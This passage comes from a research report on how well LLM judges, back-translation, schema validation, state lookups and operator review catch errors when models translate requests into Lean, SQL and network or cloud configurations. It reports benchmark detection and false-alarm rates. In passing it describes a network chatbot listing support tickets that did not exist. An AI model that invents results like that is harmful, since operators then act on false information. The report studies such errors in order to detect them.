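The false alarm rates for the two new models include rejections caused by flawed statements. Excluding these and the mixed cases, the rate is about 8% for each model, the same as for the agent. The judge had apparently not become worse, but there were far fewer errors for it to find.

The figure of four errors depends on two models from the same generation as the translators, one of which was reviewing its own work. Earlier evidence on self-evaluation suggests this review could be too lenient. When Zhang and colleagues tested the review on 57 translations that people had judged unfaithful, it classified 47 as errors and missed the rest, about one in six. Those translations came from older systems, and the review may miss more of the new models' errors.

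Lean provides evidence that doesn't depend on any model's judgment. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 accepted one new model's translation and rejected the other's, although Lean proved the two equivalent. One pair had identical text but received grades of 10 and 2. For four other rejections, Lean proved the judge's stated reason false. These and similar checks cover 15 of the 54 rejections.

Rerunning the judge did little to make its rejections more accurate. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 five more times on each rejected output. It still rejected 37 of the 50 outputs that were not translation errors, and in most runs it accepted two of the four that were. Counting only the outputs that Claude Sonnet 5 also rejected kept all four errors and removed 20 of the false alarms, but only about 12% of the remaining rejections were real errors.

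Some of the textbook claims are false as written, and requests can be faulty too. For three of these claims, GPT-6 Astra translated the false claim literally, while Claude Opus 5.5 added the condition that makes it true. GPT-5.2 gave the literal versions a score of 10 and rejected the corrected ones. On a fourth claim, it did the opposite. A developer would have to decide whether the system should follow a faulty request exactly, correct it or ask the operator, and then tell the judge which to expect.

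### Why back-translation can hide an error

Judges can also fail in the other direction and approve nearly everything. Herald translates mathematics into Lean, and its developers reported 97% accuracy on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems. To measure this, they translated the Lean back into English and had a model compare the result with the original. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025), in *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, reproduced the 97% figure but found that only 67% of the translations were correct when they checked them by hand.

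Out of every 100 translations, 33 were wrong and the automatic check rejected three, so it caught at most 9% of the errors. On DriftBench, back-translation caught 58.9%. Yousefzadeh and Cao give few details of their manual check, but even if a third of the translations they called wrong were correct, the automatic check would have caught at most 14% of the errors.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *FormalRx* that translating code back into English can hide an error. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The statement "for all natural numbers a and b, (a − b) + b = a" is therefore false when copied symbol by symbol into Lean, since (3 − 5) + 5 is 5, not 3. A model that translates the code back will probably write the original sentence, and the judge will find no difference. Comparing the request directly with the code gives the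 judge a chance to notice the error.

### ConsistencyCheck and the choice of threshold

Direct comparison does better, though results vary widely. *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConsistencyCheck, a benchmark built from 859 Lean statements that people wrote for miniF2F and for ProofNet, a collection of university-level theorems. Experts labelled whether each statement matched the original problem. They found errors in 16.4% of the miniF2F statements and 38.5% of the ProofNet statements, so specialists writing reference answers can misread the problem in mathematics too.

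Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate judge, at 85.8%. It approved 97% of the faithful statements, but its other scores imply that it caught only about 60% of the unfaithful ones. Wang and colleagues later tested newer models on the same benchmark. The false alarm rates here follow from the scores they report:

| Judge | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 38% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 73% | 13% |
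| GPT-5-mini | 68% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 2% |

The judges differ mainly in how readily they flag a statement. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models implicitly assume different error rates. The prompt probably matters too. GPT-5.2 had a false alarm rate of 38% here and about 8% on the agent's translations in *Beyond Compilation*. The prompt in *Beyond Compilation* instructed the judge not to be picky, while Wang and colleagues asked it to diagnose and correct errors as well as judge the statements. The statements also differed, so the prompt may explain only part of the gap.

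A judge that is often wrong about single outputs can still estimate a system's overall accuracy well. Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-235B-A22B to grade translations by their own model. It accepted 87.7% on miniF2F and 65.6% on ProofNet, while people accepted 86.1% and 69.4%. In their other test, a version of this judge was right only 83% of the time, so its missed errors and false alarms probably cancelled out in the totals. That does not help an operator who needs to know whether one particular configuration is right.

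### What makes formal outputs easier to judge

As with DriftBench, the requests in these tasks are more precise than most, which may help the judges. An operator who asks for a "fast" server seldom defines the word, whereas BIRD adds hints to its questions. For example, one question about abnormal levels of fibrinogen, a blood protein, comes with the normal range of 150 to 450.

The models also have more knowledge to draw on in these domains. SQL is common in public code, and the four textbooks in *Beyond Compilation* are public, so the newer models may have seen the statements in training. Commands for a particular network switch and the names a company gives its servers are much rarer online.

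Because SQL and Lean have exact meanings, a program can also settle some disagreements between readings. A developer can run two SQL queries on test data and compare the rows. Zhang and colleagues used a program that tries to prove two Lean translations equivalent. It succeeded for 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations and left the other 70 unresolved. The test cases described earlier could help settle such disagreements for configurations.

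Requests to place a service should be easier to judge in other ways. The billing request has three requirements, and judging it takes far less skill than judging a theorem in topology. The hard part is judging what the request leaves open, and judges are weaker at this even on formal tasks. Of the 65 reference queries that judges flagged in BIRD's finance questions, 16 were for questions with several defensible readings. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports that business questions often have more than one valid query. When experts clearly preferred one of two queries, model judges made the same choice 83% of the time, but the experts did not always have a clear preference.

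## Evidence from systems that configure networks and cloud services

Requests to place a cloud service or change a network often depend on facts they leave out, such as how busy each machine is or which addresses belong to a lecture hall. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 examine how language models handle such work. None tests embedding similarity or entailment as a check on the model's reading of a request. One uses language models to judge whether a new policy conflicts with existing policies, not whether it matches the request. Three score the model's output against reference answers, and one of these also tells the model to verify its own work. The remaining two rely on users' ratings and on a single worked example.

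The studies provide more information about alternatives to these checks: validating the output format, looking up the system's current state, refusing unclear requests, and having an operator confirm the result.

### How Intent Engine handles a request

Islam and Calheiros built Intent Engine to turn placement requests into a list of requirements, which another program uses to choose a machine. It works in four steps:

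1. A language model extracts the requirements into a fixed JSON format. Its instructions forbid it to invent numbers, or to specify edge or cloud unless the request does. For "the lowest memory use", it records the metric and the word "lowest" but leaves the value empty.
2. An ordinary program rejects metrics and units that the system doesn't support. It also rejects contradictions, such as CPU use both below 40% and above 60%, by checking that the lower limit for each metric is not above the upper limit.
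3. The system looks up the empty values in records of the cluster's state, which it updates every ten minutes. It retrieves the eight most relevant passages, and a language model uses them to fill in the figures.
4. A program checks that every field is present and uses supported names, units and formats, then passes the list on.

The third step searches by embedding similarity, so Intent Engine uses embeddings to find facts, not to check the reading.

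Islam and Calheiros compared the pipeline with prompting alone on their 716 requests, using GPT-4.1 mini. The table shows the share of responses with each type of error. A schema error is a malformed field, comparison sign or unit.

| Method | Unsupported requirement | Wrong or missing value | Schema error | Sum of the three rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with instructions only | 30.5% | 19.6% | 10.1% | 0.6006 |
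| Prompt with examples and step-by-step reasoning | 13.4% | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.4008 |
| Intent Engine | 0.8% | 7.7% | 0.4% | 0.0894 |

The sum, which is the average number of error types per response, fell by 85.1%, from 0.6006 to 0.0894. It is not the share of responses with an error, because one response can contain all three types. The reduction is 78% compared with the better of the two prompts.

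The gain also depends on the language model. With GPT-4.1 mini, F1 rose from 0.758 for the best prompt to 0.941 for the pipeline, but with Claude Sonnet 4.5 it rose only from 0.794 to 0.870. A rule-based parser without a language model scored 0.666, so interpreting the varied wording of the requests seems to need a language model.

### Why wrong values remain

Wrong or missing values make up 86% of Intent Engine's remaining errors. The validation steps can detect an unsupported metric by checking it against a list of supported ones. They have no such list for values, and any number from 0 to 100 is a valid percentage.

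The lookup supplies the facts, but the language model still has to pick the right one. When Islam and Calheiros removed the lookup, none of the values that depend on the cluster's state were correct. With it, F1 on these values was between 0.62 and 0.71, depending on how complex the requests were.

Larger clusters could make this harder. To find the lowest of 1,000 memory figures, the model needs either all 1,000 or a summary that contains the answer, and the eight retrieved passages may include neither. Islam and Calheiros show that the retrieved text stays at about 2,000 tokens for a simulated cluster of 1,000 machines, but they tested accuracy only on their six-machine cluster.

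They also measured how misreadings affect placement, using the 399 valid requests that at least one machine could satisfy. Placement failed for 30.8% of these with the best prompt and for 2.1% with Intent Engine. Nearly all of this improvement came from a drop in cases where no machine met the requirements as interpreted, from 29.3% to 0.8%. Placements on a machine that violated the original request fell only from 1.5% to 1.3%, or from about six requests to five.

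The pipeline therefore mostly removed failures that an operator would notice anyway, because the service would have nowhere to run. It did little to reduce placements on the wrong machine, which can go unnoticed, although these were already rare in this test.

### The right node with the wrong figure

In November 2026, Ahmed and colleagues reported that small models can match Intent Engine's accuracy without its pipeline. When the prompt included examples and asked for reasoning, Gemma 4 E4B reached an F1 of 0.943. It hallucinated in 0.8% of its responses, compared with 1.3% for Qwen3.5 4B.

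These hallucination rates are much lower than the misreading rate, which was about 12% of valid requests even for this set-up of Gemma 4 E4B. Ahmed and colleagues count a wrong last digit, an empty value or "<" in place of "≤" as a mistake rather than a hallucination.

Values that models had to look up in the cluster's state were again the weak point. The four Qwen and Gemma models scored only 0.69 to 0.74 on them, compared with at least 0.92 on requirements stated in the request. Some of the errors must be small, since Gemma 4 E4B rarely hallucinated, but even a small error can matter. If the lowest memory use is 34.271% and the model writes a limit of 34.27%, the limit excludes the node it describes.

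The mix-up described earlier between a node's storage use and its memory use is a larger error. Qwen3.5 9B found the node with the lowest memory use but wrote 18.0% instead of 34.27%. Since 34.27% is the lowest memory use in the cluster, a placement program that applied the 18.0% limit literally would find no suitable node.

Each check would need different information to catch this error:

| Check | What it needs to catch the error | What happens without it |
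|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | a reference answer with 34.27%, and an encoder that is sensitive to numbers | the request has no memory figure to compare |
| Entailment test | the cluster's figures, written as sentences in the premise | neither 18.0% nor 34.27% follows from the request |
| Judge | the cluster's figures | the judge has no basis for preferring either number |
| Sampled agreement | at least one translation with a different figure | five identical errors look reliable |
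| Schema validation | a rule that ties the value to the cluster's state | 18.0% passes as a valid percentage |
| State lookup by a program | the memory use of every node at the same moment | the program can't work out the lowest value |

A judge given the cluster's figures would have to repeat the lookup that the translator got wrong, while a program would only have to find the smallest of six numbers and compare it with the model's answer. Ahmed and colleagues recommend this kind of programmed check but did not test one.

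A program that checks the model's figure takes the metric and the direction from the model's reading of the request. If the model had misread "lowest" as "highest", the program would look up the highest memory use and confirm the error. A developer could use a judge or an entailment test to compare "lowest memory use" with the request, and the program to check the figure. The program would also have to use the same snapshot of the cluster as the translator, or it could flag a figure that was correct a few minutes earlier.

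### Conflicts with existing policies

A correctly translated request can still break a rule that the operator didn't know about. Suppose a university blocks its dormitories from a server, and an operator asks to give one computer access to that server. A checker can detect the conflict only if it knows that the computer is in a dormitory.

In *NetInspector*, Zhang, Hu and Gu (2026) tested whether language models can find such conflicts. They created 2,224 cases, 437 of them containing a conflict, from published maps of real networks. Five models judged the cases in three ways: with a simple prompt, with the raw network state and reasoning instructions added to the prompt, and with tools to look up individual facts, such as who belongs to a group or how much traffic a link can carry. In the full system, the model must look up at least one fact before giving a verdict.

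The table gives detection rates, then false alarm rates. Both are calculated from the counts that Zhang and colleagues report, assuming that each model judged all the cases.

| Model | Simple prompt | Network state in the prompt | Lookup tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61%, 3% | 95%, 8% | 96%, 2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70%, 0.3% | 89%, 4% | 88%, 1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 67%, 0.6% | 80%, 4% | 85%, 3% |
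| Qwen3-8B | 70%, 5% | 83%, 8% | 81%, 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 84%, 32% | 76%, 9% | 73%, 5% |

Adding the network state raised the detection rate for four of the five models. Replacing the raw state with lookup tools changed the detection rate by less than five percentage points but reduced false alarms for every model. This suggests that the models need information about the network to find conflicts, and that narrowing this information mainly stops them from reporting false ones.

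Zhang and colleagues claim a reduction of more than 30 percentage points in missed conflicts, but only Claude Haiku 4.5 improved that much in this comparison. They also say the full system misses about 3% of conflicts, but their table shows 4% for the best model and 12% to 27% for the other four.

Some of the gain may come from telling the models how the benchmark defines a conflict. On a link that carries 100 megabits per second, the full system's prompt treats a guaranteed minimum of 40 and a cap of 60 as a conflict because they add up to 100. A real network could satisfy both, since a cap doesn't reserve capacity.

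To save time, the system compares a new policy only with existing policies that mention one of the same machines, groups or addresses. This removes about 90% of the comparisons. Based on the published description, it could also cause the system to miss real conflicts, such as one between policies for different pairs of machines whose traffic crosses the same link.

Checking for conflicts can miss a misread request. If a model drops the CPU limit from the billing request, for example, the result probably breaks no existing policy. The experiment still shows how much judges' verdicts can improve when they receive facts that the request leaves out.

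### Self-verification and operator review

Xumi translates requests into access control lists, the rules that routers use to permit or deny traffic. *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to block ChatGPT in all exam areas during the exam period. The request doesn't include the exam areas' network addresses, so Xumi adds a table of names, addresses and router connections to the model's prompt.

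The prompt also has the model check, as it works, that each part of a rule appears in the table or the request, and that parts such as the protocol and port number are compatible. This self-evaluation happens within a single response, not in a fresh conversation.

Ding and colleagues removed one element of the prompt at a time to measure its effect on GPT-4o's accuracy. Self-verification improved accuracy by 11.2% on average, compared with 22.5% for step-by-step reasoning and 26.5% for worked examples. They report no detection rate or false alarm rate for self-verification, so it is unclear whether the model found and corrected its errors or the extra instructions helped it make fewer.

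The verification questions also don't match the most common errors. Across the four models tested, 63% of errors were wrong or incomplete lists of addresses and router connections. One table entry for a region should have produced five pairs of addresses and connections, but OpenAI's o1 returned only the first. That pair is in the table, so it passes the check for invented items. A program could find the four missing pairs by comparing the output with the table.

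After the model responds, an operator reviews the result and either approves it or explains what is wrong. Ding and colleagues tested this with 200 requests for each of three simulated networks:

| Network | Routers | Correct before feedback | Rounds of feedback until all were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 41 | 98.5% | 1 |
| Cloud | 171 | 90% | 2 |
| Very large network | 1,026 | 36% | 3 |

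On the largest network, one round of operator feedback raised accuracy from 36% to 89%. The operators were expected to say what was wrong and how to find the right answer. This is the only measurement of operator review in the six studies, and it shows that a model can correct a misreading when someone explains the error.

The test gives much less evidence about whether operators would notice the errors, because Ding and colleagues don't report how often someone approved a wrong rule. An operator who sees one correct address range may not realise that four others are missing, especially when nearly all the earlier results were right.

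Unlike NetInspector, Xumi uses an ordinary program to find conflicts. By that stage, each request has been translated into exact rules, so the program can calculate which traffic the request covers. It also accounts for the fact that routers apply the first matching rule in a list, and that some traffic never passes through a particular router. A simpler program that ignored both facts was less than a third as accurate. The calculations still depend on a correct translation, because if a rule is missing an address range, the list of conflicts will also be incomplete.

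### A chatbot on a working network

All the systems described so far ran on test requests. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (Nakamura and Eguchi, 2026) studies a chatbot that 105 engineers used to help build and run a network of about 700 devices for a 2025 trade exhibition in Japan. The chatbot used GPT-4.1 and could search the design documents, read support tickets and run commands on routers and switches, but the researchers blocked it from changing any settings.

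The engineers rated 389 of about 4,000 responses, and 68.1% of these ratings were positive. Since the engineers chose which responses to rate, the figure may not represent the rest. It also measures helpfulness rather than whether the chatbot read the request correctly. Specialists from equipment makers gave only 32 ratings, of which 43.8% were positive. Nakamura and Eguchi attribute this lower share to the specialists' weaker understanding of what the chatbot could do.

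The chatbot ran 1,427 commands, of which 14.9% failed because of syntax errors. Nakamura and Eguchi don't report how many of the others did what the engineer wanted. Several examples show how a command or an answer can go wrong:

- Asked for basic settings for a Cisco 8000 router, the chatbot assumed the wrong operating system and wrote commands for that one.
- Asked to find links that used a certain routing protocol and had the wrong packet size, it tried to do both steps in one command instead of first listing the links and then checking their sizes.
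- Asked for the tickets assigned to an organisation, it listed only tickets that didn't exist.
- Asked whether an address was reachable, it tested the connection from one of the routers, where a routing problem made the test fail.

A program could catch the invented tickets by looking up their numbers, and the wrong operating system if it had a list of router models. The combined command is harder to catch because, although some routers rejected it as invalid, others ran it and returned no useful output. The chatbot reported the problem, but a less careful system could take an empty result to mean that every link was set correctly.

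The problem with the reachability test is partly that the request didn't say where to test from. If the engineer wanted to know whether visitors could reach the address, a test from a router could give a misleading answer even if the command was valid and the chatbot reported the result accurately.

The chatbot couldn't change settings, so the study gives no evidence about the damage a misread command could do. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* found the same gap in the wider literature, where the evidence is fairly strong for systems that only read information and much less complete for those that change configurations.

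### What a program can establish about meaning

Looking up names and values works well for catching errors in what the model wrote, but less well for catching what it left out. Zhang, Daireaux and Alyaev (2026), in *Before Blaming the LLM, Diagnose the Workflow*, analyse a case of this kind from oil and gas drilling. Their system translates requests into statements that use an ontology (a formal vocabulary for a particular field) with about 2,250 types of object and 200 relations between them.

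An engineer asked for a description of the "Bottom Hole Depth" signal. The model wrote that it measures a depth and comes from the bottom of the hole. The reference answer also separates the measured data from the signal that carries it and specifies a frame of reference, in this case distance along the curved path of the well. Without that frame, another program can't determine whether the depth was measured along the well or straight down.

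Zhang and colleagues say a good output must follow the grammar of the formal language, use only terms from the ontology, and adequately represent the intended meaning. A program can check the first two conditions and whether each relation connects the right types of object. The model's answer may pass all of these checks because it is well formed and contains nothing invented.

A program can go further if someone has written a template that requires a frame of reference for depth signals. It can then flag a missing frame of reference without understanding the request. The same approach would work for a rule that every billing service must encrypt its traffic. But specialists have to write the templates, and Zhang and colleagues say a team is unlikely to anticipate all of them. They add that a judge without the relevant templates or background knowledge may also miss the omission.

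The paper illustrates its position with this one example, so it gives no error rates. The example clearly shows the limit of format checks, because the missing frame of reference is an assumption engineers in the field tend to leave unstated.

### Refusing unclear requests and asking about them

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system should check whether a request contains enough information before translating it, and ask a specific question if it doesn't. They did not test this, and none of the other five studies measured clarifying questions. Two of those five measured whether a system recognises a request it shouldn't translate, which it must do before it can ask a useful question.

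Intent Engine rejected 192 of the 195 invalid requests in its dataset, and the best small models rejected up to 191. The small models rejected none of the 521 valid requests without reasoning, and at most 6.9% with reasoning. If each rejection were replaced with a question, operators would get few unnecessary questions.

However, the wording of these requests was unusually simple. Ahmed and colleagues rewrote each one in three ways: with extra sentences around it, with its requirements in a different order, and as a hurried list with typing errors. They then tested two Qwen and two Gemma models, each with four prompts. The rejection rate for invalid requests fell in 15 of the 16 set-ups, by up to 18.8 percentage points. The drop was usually smaller when the prompt included examples. Islam and Calheiros didn't test Intent Engine on rewritten requests.

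When the small models failed to reject an invalid request, they most often wrote a single placement, such as "edge", and ignored the rest of the request, so the incomplete answer looked complete. Across all ten models and four prompts, 43% of responses to invalid requests contained at least one requirement.

High rejection rates also don't show that a system recognises subtle ambiguity. One ambiguous request in the dataset is for a place "somewhere sensible, with enough headroom and generally good performance", which is obviously vague. The dataset counts "keep CPU utilization below 65%" as valid and clear, although it leaves open whether the limit applies to the average or to every moment. A system that asked which was meant would score worse.

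When a request names both the edge and the cloud, asking the operator a question can be better than rejecting the request or guessing. The dataset has 12 such requests and treats them as contradictory. With instructions alone, none of the small models rejected any of them, and the best set-up rejected 10. Intent Engine's published validation rule combines "edge" and "cloud" into "both", which would be right for an operator who wants a copy of the service in each place, but one who wants only a single copy would have to choose a location. The system can ask which the operator means.
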